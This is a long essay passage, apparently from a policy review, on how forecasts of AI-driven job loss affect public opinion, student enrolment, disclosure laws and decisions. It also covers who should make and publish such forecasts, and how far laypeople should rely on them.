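Zhang had already found in three experiments that information about automation did little to change political views. According to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019), people who learned that automation threatened more jobs than trade or immigration remained just as opposed to both. A summary from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center confirms that they were also no more likely to support retraining. Golin and Rauh note that people did update their beliefs about automation. Zhang concluded that economic anxiety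 might not be the main reason people supported Donald Trump, and suggested that some might instead feel threatened by groups such as immigrants. If so, a better forecast about jobs would do little to change their politics.

### When people hear about their own occupation

Golin and Rauh found larger political effects when they made the threat personal. They asked workers to estimate their own chance of losing their job, then showed half of them the average estimate for their occupation and how it compared with their own. The other half received no further information.

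The occupational figure was the average guess of workers in similar jobs in a 2020 survey, not really an expert forecast. Golin and Rauh told some people that it came from workers like them, and others that it came from a study by expert economists at Oxford, who had in fact analysed the survey. The "expert" label made no significant difference to the results, so people seem to have responded more to the number than to its source.

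The table shows how workers responded when the figure was higher than their own estimate. Changes in support for redistribution are in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Up to 50 points higher | 50 to 100 points higher |
|---|---|---|
| Support for redistribution | +0.12 | +0.34 |
| Stated likelihood of joining or staying in a union | +2.8 points | +9.3 points |
| Intention to retrain or change occupation | No clear effect | No clear effect |

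The effects in the right-hand column are substantial, but they apply to workers who had thought their jobs were fairly safe and then saw a very alarming figure. These workers also wanted an average income tax rate four percentage points higher. Most workers received a much smaller surprise, and the effects on them were modest.

The most dramatic result was that workers who received the worst news appeared to want monthly universal basic income payments more than twice as high. But Golin and Rauh measured this on a logarithmic scale, which greatly magnifies changes from zero. If one worker in nine had moved from wanting no payment to wanting $1,000 a month, that would account for the result even if nobody else had changed their mind.

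The experiment also shows why a link between fear and behaviour can mislead. Among workers who received no information, those most afraid of automation were much more likely to plan to retrain or change occupation. But giving workers a higher estimate of their risk didn't make them more likely to plan either change. Perhaps people who already want to leave their jobs also tend to think those jobs have no future. Workers may also need an affordable course and a safer occupation to move into before they plan a change.

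### When people hear a political message

Politicians usually interpret forecasts for voters as well as reporting them. Battiston and colleagues showed three groups different statements about AI and automation from a fictional politician. The politician promised new jobs and higher productivity in the optimistic statement, warned of fewer jobs and worse conditions in the pessimistic one, and described both possibilities in the balanced one. A fourth group saw no statement. The table shows the difference each statement made, in percentage points.

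| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No significant change |

Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI reduces people's readiness to act. Their results support this for the optimistic and balanced statements, but the pessimistic one neither increased nor reduced people's readiness to act. It made them more likely to want government action and to mention job losses as a reason.

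The statements also made opinion slightly less polarised. The pessimistic one mostly affected people who had been optimistic about AI, and the optimistic one mostly affected pessimists. Such statements may therefore be of limited use to a party that wants to energise its existing supporters.

The effects on policy views didn't last. About two months later, Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the respondents again and found no differences between the groups. The United States had held a presidential election in the meantime, and one short statement is unlikely to influence people as much as two months of news. Hearing a forecast every week might have a more lasting effect, but none of these experiments tested that.

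### Why the experiments produced different results

Whose job was at risk helps explain why the studies' results differ. Menon and Zhang described a threat to workers in general, while Golin and Rauh gave each person a figure for their own occupation. Golin and Rauh cite a 2022 study by Ladreit that supports this explanation. Information about the whole economy changed people's view of the national risk, but not their view of the risk to their own occupation or their policy preferences.

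A personal threat from AI doesn't always increase support for the same policies. Battiston and colleagues describe an experiment by Anelli and others in which workers watched a language model perform the main task of their own job. This increased their support for taxing automation and regulating AI, but not for conventional redistribution. Perhaps people who see a machine doing their work want to slow automation, while those who are only told a probability want insurance against bad luck.

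Opposite reactions can also cancel out in an average. Arntz and colleagues gave some respondents scientific information about automation's likely effect on employment, which reduced their concern. But how it changed the policies they wanted depended on what they had believed beforehand, and some people moved in opposite directions. If half of a sample becomes ten points more supportive of retraining and the other half ten points less, the average stays the same even though everyone responded.

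AI may change people's political views even without frightening them. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) had some of their 1,041 British participants use generative AI. Using it didn't make them feel more at risk, and it improved their opinion of the technology, but they still became more supportive of progressive social policy. Governments therefore can't assume that public demand for help will rise and fall with worry about jobs.

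### The fall in computing enrolment

Students have changed their behaviour more visibly than the people in these experiments. The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) shows that enrolment in computer and information science fell by 12.4% at four-year US colleges in autumn 2026, by 12.3% at two-year colleges and by 10.4% among graduate students. Total undergraduate enrolment rose by 0.6%. Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026) reports that computing enrolment fell over two years by 18.4% among undergraduates and by 27.1% among graduate students.

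That headline gives a cause, but enrolment figures can't show why students made their choices. Some may have heard predictions that AI would replace programmers. Others may have reacted to seeing recent graduates struggle to find work rather than to any forecast. ABC News' *AI boom means everyone wants to dabble in computer science* (2026) reports that hiring of junior software developers had already slowed and that job postings had dropped.

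Computing enrollment had also grown unusually fast before it fell. MarketWatch (2026) reports that the University of Tennessee in Knoxville had 291 computer science undergraduates in 2015, 672 in 2024 and 555 a year later. Even after that 17% fall, the department had nearly twice as many students as a decade earlier. Some decline was likely once computing no longer seemed a sure route to a high salary.

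Other students have moved to related subjects. Data science and data analytics had nearly 80,000 students by autumn 2025, five years after the US government began classifying them separately, according to the National Student Clearinghouse. At Northwestern University, fewer new students are majoring in computer science, but so many students from other departments want to take computer science classes that Northwestern is trying to hire three more professors. Those students may have heard the same forecasts and concluded that they should learn about AI.

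Money is a weaker explanation. The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master’s Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) mentions the cost of college and new limits on federal loans for graduate students. These could have reduced graduate enrolment, but it fell by only 1.6% overall, far less than in computing. They also can't easily explain why undergraduates left computing while enrolment in health subjects at four-year colleges grew by 6.2%.

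Forecasts probably contributed to the fall in computing enrollment, but nobody can yet say how much. Researchers could learn more by comparing computing with other subjects that lead to jobs highly exposed to AI, but where hiring has held up. If students are leaving those subjects too, forecasts are probably influencing their choices, but if only computing is losing students, its weak job market is the more likely cause.

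A career forecast can also change the outcome it predicts. In an invented example, a city has 1,000 junior programming jobs a year and 1,200 new graduates competing for them. After hearing a forecast that AI will cut the jobs to 800, a third of students choose another field, leaving 800 graduates. If the forecast is right, all of them can find work, and the warning has spared 400 people a wasted degree. If there are still 1,000 jobs, employers are short of 200 programmers, and at least 200 people have given up a career they could have had.

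The risk of a mistaken warning is considerable, as Hinton's prediction about radiologists showed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics still projects growth in computer and mathematical jobs, though it may well be underestimating AI.

### Does the worry itself do harm?

Golin and Rauh found some evidence that alarming forecasts could discourage people from taking part in politics. The more the figure workers saw exceeded their own estimate, the more likely they were to say they wouldn't vote. A gap of 100 points raised that likelihood by about five percentage points, so a more typical gap of 20 points would raise it by about one. The information had no clear effect on populist attitudes overall, although workers who were already afraid of automation were more likely to hold them.

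Harm to mental health is harder to establish. Anxious people may be more likely to expect automation to take their jobs, so a link between anxiety and that expectation wouldn't prove that forecasts made anyone ill. Golin and Rauh's design could separate cause from effect if researchers added questions about sleep and anxiety, then repeated them several months later. The effects that Battiston and colleagues found were short-lived, which suggests that a single forecast probably does little lasting damage. The effect may be quite different for someone who reads about job losses every day or whose employer has just announced cuts.

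Reassuring people also has risks. Arntz and colleagues reduced people's worry by telling them that research had found automation's overall effect on employment to be about zero. This fairly summarized the research, which mostly concerned earlier technologies. If AI displaces workers much faster than those technologies did, people who were reassured will have had less reason to save money or learn new skills while they still had time.

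## Who is responsible for making and publishing forecasts

Forecasts can affect what people study and how governments spend, so it matters who has a duty to make them as well as who makes them best. A superforecaster can stop forecasting without wronging anyone, but a finance ministry has to continue even if its economists forecast badly, because it must plan a budget. An organisation that owes the public a forecast but lacks the skill to make it can pay someone else to do so.

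### Four grounds for a duty

An AI company knows how its unreleased models perform, and an employer knows which jobs it plans to leave unfilled. Having such private information is one reason for a duty to the public, but it supports a duty to disclose facts more than a duty to forecast. A company could publish its test results and leave the forecasting to people with less to gain. If some details would help rivals or criminals, it could release them later or give them only to a regulator.

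AI companies may also be responsible for forecasting changes to jobs because they help cause those changes. Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act, introduced in 2026, would tax large technology companies to help workers through the change. In supporters' statements collected by Kelly's office (*Make AI Work for Americans Act*, 2026), the civil rights leader Al Sharpton says that companies profiting from AI "have an obligation to the workers that technology displaces". That is a good argument for compensation, but a company can pay into a fund without forecasting anything. Causing a change also creates some duty to look ahead, just as drug companies must test for side effects before they sell a drug. However, AI developers don't decide whom other firms lay off, so employers share the responsibility.

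People who must act on a forecast have a reason to get one, but not necessarily a duty to make one. An 18-year-old choosing a degree needs some view of the future but has no duty to publish a probability. The case for a duty is stronger for those who choose on behalf of others, such as a college deciding which courses to offer thousands of students. Even they may not need a precise probability. Sarma and colleagues point out that defence planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is.

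The strongest reason to make governments responsible for forecasts is that they answer to the public. They spend public money and can compel companies to provide data, so citizens are entitled to know what future their government is planning for. In *From Prediction to Foresight*, Pérez-Ortiz (2024) argues that governments should remain accountable for the future they help shape and should open their forecasting to public scrutiny. But governments also have their own interests. For example, a forecast of rising unemployment is unwelcome before an election, which is a reason to give the work to a body that ministers don't control.

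Together, these grounds suggest that companies and employers owe the public information, and that governments owe it a forecast, which they can commission from others.

### What AI companies gain from their forecasts

Critics have good reason to call AI companies' forecasts marketing. A prediction that human-level AI will arrive soon can attract investors, ambitious recruits and customers who fear being left behind. It can also give company leaders influence over the law, because politicians will want advice from people who seem to know what is coming.

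Senator Josh Hawley argued for a bill on AI layoffs by saying that "experts" projected unemployment of up to 10–20% within five years, according to *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026). Dario Amodei gave the same range in an interview quoted in Print & Promo Marketing's *Bipartisan Bill Seeks Transparency on AI-Driven Job Losses*. If Amodei was Hawley's source, Hawley attributed one company leader's prediction to experts in general.

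Amodei's warning could help sell Anthropic's products, since it implies that they may soon replace many of an employer's staff. But it also invites taxes and regulation, so readers can't work out his motive from the forecast alone.

The best reply to the critics is that company leaders were among the most accurate groups in Todd's recent scoring. A forecaster with a stake in the outcome can still be accurate. Suppose AI will first be able to do a certain job in 2029. A company leader who has seen unreleased models privately expects 2029 but says 2028 to please investors. An outsider with nothing to gain, who has seen only last year's models, says 2032. The leader's forecast is off by one year despite the bias, while the outsider's is off by three.

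That doesn't make the leader's next forecast trustworthy. If a company would predict rapid progress regardless of its evidence, its prediction gives readers no new information, even when it comes true.

Companies could make it easier to tell whether their forecasts depend on evidence. They could publish probabilities for events in the next year, with clear criteria for judging whether each event happened, and state what the forecaster stands to gain. They could also give their internal forecasts to an outside organisation to publish later, so that outsiders could check whether a company had told the public the same thing it told its board.

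The most useful thing AI companies could disclose may be how much of their AI research they have automated. Sarma and colleagues consider this the most relevant early sign of a sudden acceleration, and say planners should revise longer timelines if the share exceeds 50%. The companies are best placed to measure it, but each may hesitate to publish first for fear of helping competitors or attracting regulators. An industry agreement or a government scheme for sharing the figures could solve that problem.

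US senators have also proposed rules requiring certain AI companies to disclose more, which the Federal Trade Commission would enforce (Gold, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, September 2026).

### Disputes over what companies publish

AI companies already release some useful data, such as the usage records behind the Bureau of Labor Statistics' exposure categories. These records show which tasks people use AI for, but not whether their employers then hire fewer staff. Each company's records also cover only its own users, and the company decides what to release.

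A dispute at OpenAI shows why that last point matters. Tom Cunningham, whose argument about economists' disagreements was tested by Karger and his colleagues, left OpenAI's economic research team in September 2025. Four people told Wired that the company had become more reluctant to publish research on AI's possible economic harms and that this had contributed to at least two departures, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. In a parting message, Cunningham reportedly described a tension between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm".

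OpenAI responded that it had hired a chief economist and widened the scope of its economic research, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. The evidence against the company is limited, since Wired's sources were anonymous and Cunningham declined to comment. But these changes wouldn't address the complaint, which was about what the company allowed its researchers to publish.

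Selective publication can mislead readers even if every published study is sound. Suppose an AI company's researchers complete five reassuring studies and five alarming ones, and the company releases only the reassuring ones. Outside reviewers wouldn't detect the omission by checking the published studies for errors. Medical researchers reduce this problem by registering trials before they begin, so that others can notice when results never appear. AI companies could do the same with their economic studies.

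Employees may also be afraid to correct a misleading impression. In October 2026, OpenAI parted ways with three researchers who it said had broken its rules on sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). The three safety researchers disputed their dismissals and warned of a "chilling" effect on other staff (Dent, *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, 2026). Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, but either way, the public shouldn't depend on employees risking their jobs to reveal what a company knows.

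### Independent forecasters and scientific panels

Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. One of their examples is FrontierMath, a mathematics test used in several of the forecasting contests. OpenAI paid for its development and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know this until the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score.

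o3 later scored lower on Epoch AI's own test. A different model version or testing method can change a score, so the gap doesn't prove that OpenAI misused the problems. But forecasters had been using OpenAI's score as the starting point for their predictions, so a doubtful score could have distorted forecasts by people with no connection to the company.

Complete independence is hard to achieve. Independent organisations will often need to recruit people who learned the subject inside AI companies, and may need those companies' permission to test unreleased models. METR, for example, now employs Cunningham, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI in a Bad Light*. Even the RAND review depended on the industry it assessed, because models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did most of the drafting. Sarma and colleagues directed, checked and revised the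 text, and disclosed the models' role at the start so readers can allow for it.

Two international efforts bring together scientific evidence on AI for governments. The United Nations General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026. The panel must produce a yearly summary that is relevant to policy but does not recommend particular policies. The second main edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and backed by about 30 countries, appeared in February 2026.

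Both bodies mainly assess existing research, so they are well suited to explaining where experts disagree. They can't make up for missing company data or a shortage of good forecasts. A yearly report may also be too slow. Sarma and colleagues warn that if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s, governments will need indicators that they can update much more often.

### Laws on reporting job losses

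Employers know best why they cut jobs, and lawmakers have begun to demand that information. The table shows the main US measures as of early December 2026.

| Measure | What employers would report | Status |
|---|---|---|
| New York's layoff notices | Whether AI contributed to a mass layoff | In use since 2025 |
| Connecticut's Public Act 26-15 | Whether a mass layoff is connected to AI or other new technology | In force since October 2026 |
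| California's SB 951 | Which jobs and tasks AI is replacing in a mass layoff, and the type of AI | Signed 30 September 2026 |
| New York's AI Labor Information Act | Yearly estimates of jobs lost, gained and left unfilled because of AI | Passed June 2026; awaiting the governor in September |
| Federal AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Layoffs related to AI, every quarter | Proposed |
| Federal AI Workforce PREPARE Act | Whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff; other data voluntarily | Proposed |

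New York's experience so far is discouraging. Giella reports that no employer cited AI in a layoff notice in the year after the state added the question. Yet employers across the United States publicly attributed 142,393 announced job cuts to AI between January and November 2026, 21% of the total. Employers may be exaggerating AI's role to investors or concealing it from the state. The employment lawyer Michael Goldfarb blames unclear rules and told Giella that the checkbox will be only a formality without better guidance.

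California's law requires much more detail. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), it applies to workplaces with at least 75 employees when they lay off 50 or more within 30 days, and to some closures and relocations. The state must publish a summary of the AI-related notices every quarter. Giella gives July 2027 as the starting date, but the text doesn't specify one, and most new California laws take effect on 1 January.

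The law may miss AI's main effect on employment. The economist Liya Palagashvili told a Senate hearing in July that the data on young workers in jobs exposed to AI fitted slower hiring better than layoffs, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026). An earlier version of the California bill would have required employers to notify the state when they stopped hiring for a job because of AI, according to the California Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 951* (2026). The final version only orders a study of the subject by 2028. The California Chamber of Commerce had opposed the bill because of compliance costs and possible penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

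New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S8706B* (2026) would require companies to estimate how many previously filled posts they had decided not to fill because of AI. It would apply to companies that do business in the state and either have more than 50 employees or are publicly traded. Late reports could cost them up to $500 a day, although they would have 90 days to correct the problem, according to Thompson Coburn's *New York Legislature Passes AI Workforce Impact Disclosure Bill*.

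In early September, lawmakers were still urging Governor Kathy Hochul to act, according to *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026). Cronin, Small and Whitman (2026) note in *Employment Updates from the End of New York's 2026 Legislative Session* that a final decision could take until the end of December.

Even honest employers may not know how many jobs AI has displaced. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* (2026) questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI. A law's wording can also change the count. California's wording covers layoffs that AI caused "in whole or in substantial part", while the New York bill covers workers displaced "in full or in part". If a firm dismisses 100 people mainly because sales have fallen, but a chatbot makes it easier to manage without them, all 100 could be counted in New York and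 none in California.

Combining sources may produce better data than asking employers what caused changes in employment. Palagashvili suggested linking firms' answers about AI use to their actual hiring and wages. Researchers could then compare firms that use AI with similar firms that don't, much as Humlum and Vestergaard did in Denmark. The federal PREPARE Act would add questions about AI to official surveys, which could help.

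### Forecasts that change what they predict

Even with perfect data, a forecaster would face the problem that people react to forecasts. The classic example is Moore's law, the prediction that the number of components on a computer chip would keep doubling at regular intervals. Gordon Moore based it on a trend he had observed, but the chip industry later used it to plan research and investment. Sarma and colleagues quote Moore calling it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't match the predicted pace.

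Forecasts of human-level AI could work in the same way by attracting money and talented researchers. AI companies would then benefit twice from predicting an early date, since the prediction raises money and the money makes it more likely to come true. Pérez-Ortiz sees a similar risk in forecasts that AI systems produce or spread, because these could influence markets and officials on a large scale.

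A forecaster can allow for this effect in principle. Suppose human-level AI has a 15% chance of arriving by 2035 if nobody publishes a forecast, and that each percentage point in a widely believed forecast adds 0.4 points by attracting investment. If the forecaster publishes *f*, the true probability becomes:

15% + 0.4 × *f*

Publishing 15% would raise the true probability to 21%, so the forecast would be too low. Publishing 25% would make the true probability exactly 25%. Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that election forecasters could correct for their influence on voters in a similar way. But to make this correction, forecasters need to know how strongly people will react, and nobody has a good estimate of that for AI.

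If a forecast of heavy job losses persuades a government to slow automation, the losses may never happen, and the forecaster will seem to have been wrong. Forecasters would avoid some of this unfairness if they published separate forecasts for what happens with and without government action.

### False alarms and missed warnings

Forecasters must also decide how cautious to be, and evidence alone can't settle that. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists have to make value judgements because no evidence makes a hypothesis certain. They must decide how much evidence is enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should demand stronger proof that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

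Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk. With AI and jobs, the two possible mistakes are a false alarm and a failure to warn. GovAI notes that overreacting could waste resources, while preparing too little could leave workers without support.

A simple formula shows how values affect the decision. Let *F* be the cost of preparing for job losses that don't happen, and *M* the net cost of being unprepared for ones that do. A government that wants to minimise the expected cost should prepare if the probability of the losses is greater than:

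*F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

Suppose needless preparation would cost $10 billion. An official who puts the cost of being unprepared at $40 billion should prepare if the probability of needing to exceeds 20%, while one who puts it at $10 billion should wait until the probability exceeds 50%. Given a forecast of 30%, the first should prepare and the second should wait, even though neither has misunderstood the evidence.

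The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists can report the probabilities of hypotheses instead of accepting or rejecting them, and let other people decide what to do. This is good advice for forecasters, because their readers have different things to lose. A student may fear giving up a promising career for nothing, while a government may fear having no help ready for a million unemployed people. A forecaster who exaggerates to protect one of them will mislead the other.

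The Brier score supports Jeffrey's advice because it rewards honesty. Suppose a forecaster believes that mass layoffs have a 20% chance but says 40% to encourage people to prepare. The expected score is:

Saying 20%: 0.2 × (0.2 − 1)² + 0.8 × (0.2 − 0)² = 0.16

Saying 40%: 0.2 × (0.4 − 1)² + 0.8 × (0.4 − 0)² = 0.20

Lower scores are better, and exaggerating should raise a forecaster's score. But this discourages exaggeration only on questions that someone will score, so a person who exaggerates the chance of human-level AI by 2045 risks very little.

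Giving probabilities doesn't remove every value judgement either. Rudner had anticipated this reply, objecting that a scientist who reports a probability must still decide that the evidence for that number is good enough. Forecasters can partly answer him by giving a range, but they must then decide how wide to make it.

Heather Douglas strengthened the argument in 2000 by showing that scientists make such choices long before they reach a conclusion. In her main example, experts disagreed about which of the same slides of rat livers showed cancer, and their judgments affected how dangerous the chemical dioxin seemed. Counting AI layoffs involves similar borderline cases, and including more of them produces more false alarms but misses fewer real losses.

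Jeffrey's reply therefore works well for the final number but less well for the definitions and data behind it. Forecasters can deal with much of the remaining problem by publishing results under more than one definition. For instance, the Bureau of Labor Statistics could publish a projection that assumes rapid AI progress alongside its usual one. The bureau wouldn't have to decide which mistake is worse, and readers who worry about missing a warning would have a figure to plan with.

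Governments can also rely less on forecasts by linking help to events. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) describes a bill that Senate Democrats introduced in October 2026. Once unemployment reached 8.5%, the bill would let unemployment benefits last 52 weeks instead of the current maximum of about 26, so nobody would need to predict when AI will displace workers. But choosing 8.5% also means choosing between the two mistakes. The economists in Karger's survey expected unemployment in 2050 to be well below that level even with rapid AI progress, so the extra help might never start.

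## Whether the forecasts should concern everyone

A government can wait until unemployment reaches a set level before it pays extra benefits, but a student choosing a degree or a worker thinking about retraining usually has to decide sooner. How closely they should follow AI forecasts depends partly on what it means to worry.

### Believing, feeling and acting

Worrying about AI and jobs can mean believing there is a real risk, feeling anxious about it, or taking precautions against it, and each can be reasonable without the others. Polls measure all three. Expecting fewer jobs is a belief, feeling more concerned than excited is an emotion, and signing a petition is an action.

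A retired bookkeeper may have good grounds for thinking that AI will probably displace most bookkeepers by 2035. But she has no job to lose, and her worrying won't help people who do.

Anxiety can be reasonable in someone who has no opinion about the forecasts. Suppose a firm has just laid off two payroll clerks, and a third clerk doesn't know whether AI was the reason. His anxiety is useful if it leads him to ask about the firm's plans, but once he has done all he can, it only makes him miserable.

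A person can also act sensibly without believing the forecasts or feeling anxious. Someone who thinks AI is overrated should still save a few months' living costs, because people lose their jobs in ordinary recessions too. Forecasters who want people to prepare therefore don't have to frighten them. Fear may not lead people to prepare, since Golin and Rauh's alarming figures didn't make workers more likely to plan to retrain.

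### The case for leaving forecasts to specialists

Nobody has time to check more than a small part of what they believe. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) gives examples from his own life, such as believing that smoking causes lung cancer without having the evidence himself. He argues that people who tried to think independently about everything would have cruder and less reliable beliefs than people who trusted experts. Even a lesser expert would usually know more than they did. *Facing Epistemic Authorities* adds that unrestricted critical thinking helps conspiracy theories spread.

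This argument supports trusting engineers about bridges more than it supports trusting AI researchers about timelines. Hardwig claims that experts are more reliable only where long study is an effective way to find the answer, and Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of old predictions suggests that timelines don't meet that condition. Hardwig also concedes that rational deference is impossible for people who can't find out who the experts are. The New Atlantis' *Hard to Believe* similarly distinguishes the charge of an electron, where trusting experts works well, from questions such as the minimum wage, where experts often disagree and trusting them helps a citizen little. Forecasts about AI and jobs are much more like the minimum wage question.

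Another reason to ignore forecasts is that they may be too unreliable to act on. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue this about estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI to compare. Astronomers can use physics and records of small asteroid impacts to estimate how often large ones happen, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In the 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the risk by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

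Past accuracy can't show which group to believe about such rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event but never gives a figure below 1%. This forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. But if the true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the habit would worsen the average Brier score by only about 0.0000003. They calculate that detecting the difference reliably would take roughly a trillion forecasts.

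They conclude that governments should not restrict AI development on the basis of these estimates, and they expect such restrictions to increase the risk. One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the danger, nobody can be confident that restrictions would make it worse. This is a fair objection to their prediction, but it doesn't address their other argument, that a government that limits people's freedom must be able to justify the limits to them.

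Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to private decision-makers using extinction forecasts, and they think forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects can help governments. So their argument gives a worker no reason to ignore a forecast of next year's hiring. It does count against relying on an exact date for human-level AI, because forecasts of that date, like extinction forecasts, lack similar past cases and a proven theory.

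### Do dates change what anyone should do?

Some people who take human-level AI seriously doubt that better forecasts of when it will arrive would help much. Brundage (2022), in *Why AGI timeline research/discourse might be overrated*, drew on his policy work at OpenAI. He and his colleagues had been confident that AI would get much better at producing language and images between 2020 and 2022, but knowing this didn't help them prepare much. Somebody still had to examine each new system and deal with problems that nobody had forecast. He thought most useful policies, such as better safety testing, would be the same for any reasonable range of dates.

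In *Enough about AI timelines*, Elmore (2025) makes the point more forcefully. She leads PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of the most advanced AI until it is safe to continue. She argues that a plan is probably too fragile if every small change in the forecasts affects it. That is good advice, but her own plan is robust only for people who already accept that the danger is great and near. Someone who thinks human-level AI is 50 years away has much less reason to support a pause now.

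Brundage later changed his mind about the value of forecasting. In October 2024, he wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that most policymakers won't act unless they think a problem is urgent, so if AI is urgent, someone has to give them credible evidence of it. He compared the situation to the many warnings about pandemics before COVID.

Urgent forecasts may not persuade policymakers either. In *Most policymakers cannot feel a higher sense of urgency*, Seifert writes that policymakers constantly hear scientists predict catastrophe within a few years, and that a handful of close advisers have more influence on policymakers' priorities. Warnings can also backfire. According to Tech Policy Press' *The End of the Beginning for AI Policy*, advocates gave some decision-makers an exaggerated sense of how soon AI would help people create dangerous pathogens, which could make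 later, better-supported warnings less believable.

Brundage's next warning came in December 2024, when he wrote in *Time's Up for AI Policy* that the United States needed comprehensive AI regulation by the end of 2025. The year ended without it. He may have been right about the need, but his urgent deadline was not enough to produce a law.

### The case for general concern

The public will bear most of the losses if AI displaces many workers, but having a lot to lose doesn't make people good forecasters. In the 2022 tournament, the public did much worse than experts and superforecasters. Jeffrey argued that forecasters can supply the probabilities and leave the decisions to others. For example, a worker can accept an economist's forecast and still be the best judge of whether to spend her savings on retraining.

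Governments also need public consent for expensive policies. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a policymaker who acts on a probability should be able to explain it to the public. That requires a public willing to listen to the explanation and question it. Critics may reply that most people don't know how chatbots work.

But citizens don't need to know that to ask useful questions. *The Public Understanding of What?* (2022) argues that science education should aim to produce "competent outsiders" rather than bring everyone's understanding closer to that of experts. A competent outsider might not know how a chatbot works but could ask whether a party's jobs policy would still be adequate if AI advanced twice as fast as expected. *Citizenry incompetence and the epistemic structure of society* (De Brasi, 2018) similarly argues that dividing intellectual work can support democracy, provided citizens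 have a certain intellectual character.

Disagreement among experts is another reason for the public to take an interest. A bus driver can't settle when or how AI will affect jobs if AI researchers and economists can't, but he only has to know that credible forecasts vary widely, and to notice when a politician or a newspaper presents one of them as certain.

Finally, if everyone defers to the forecasters, nobody checks the forecasts. Dellsén, in *We Owe It to Others to Think for Ourselves*, accepts that thinking for yourself often doesn't improve your own chance of being right, because you could adopt the view of someone equally reliable. He argues that it benefits other people, because a consensus is more reliable if those who share it have examined the question themselves.

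Dellsén limits this duty to people whom others might consult, so it falls mainly on experts. *Epistemic Obligations of the Laity* also argues that experts and laypeople have fundamentally different obligations. That excuses most of the public on the question of when human-level AI will arrive, but workers are a source of evidence about AI's effect on jobs. An accountant knows which parts of her work AI now does and whether her firm still hires trainees. If she repeats a newspaper's forecast when a survey asks about her job, researchers lose evidence they can't easily get elsewhere.

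### Choosing whom to trust

People who decide to trust the experts still have to decide which ones. Forecasters on Metaculus gave 2030 for human-level AI, while the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave 2047. The two forecasts use different definitions, but someone who wants a date to plan around must still choose between them, and so must judge whether forecasting practice or technical knowledge matters more.

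Goldman's tests can help with this choice, but they don't remove the need for judgement. Neither does asking one expert to recommend another, since, as Hardwig observes, a patient who asks doctors to name a good cardiologist is still relying on doctors.

Even people who follow AI closely may be relying on very few sources. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke (2022) suspected that most people who stated a timeline had not worked it out themselves, and that their dates might all rest on the knowledge of the same ten or so people.

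Copied forecasts can hide disagreement. Suppose ten analysts study the question independently and choose 2028, 2030, 2032, 2034, 2036, 2040, 2045, 2050, 2060 and 2075. Their median is 2038. The analyst who chose 2030 then becomes famous, and 90 other people adopt that date. In a survey of all 100, the median is now 2030 and 91% of respondents agree on it, although nobody has discovered anything new.

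Clarke proposes that people say whose forecast they are using. "I use the Metaculus median" is more informative than "I think 2030" because listeners then know not to count the same forecast twice. A reader commenting on his post describes a less obvious form of deference. When someone gives technical reasons for a date, listeners may believe they are judging those reasons when they are just trusting the speaker. They may also never hear the opposing reasons.

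Laypeople can reduce these problems without becoming experts. They can use a published range instead of a single date, and learn the main reason for the range and what evidence would change it. Someone who knows only a predicted date, such as 2030, won't know whether new developments should change the forecast.

### When a forecast should change a decision

Suppose an office worker can retrain for $10,000. If AI takes her present job, retraining will save her $60,000 in lost pay, but if she keeps the job, she will have wasted the money. On average, retraining pays if:

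chance of losing the job × $60,000 > $10,000

The chance must therefore be greater than one in six, or about 17%. The table applies this to four forecasts.

| Chance of losing the job | Expected saving | Saving minus cost | Retrain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $6,000 | −$4,000 | No |
| 30% | $18,000 | +$8,000 | Yes |
| 40% | $24,000 | +$14,000 | Yes |
| 60% | $36,000 | +$26,000 | Yes |

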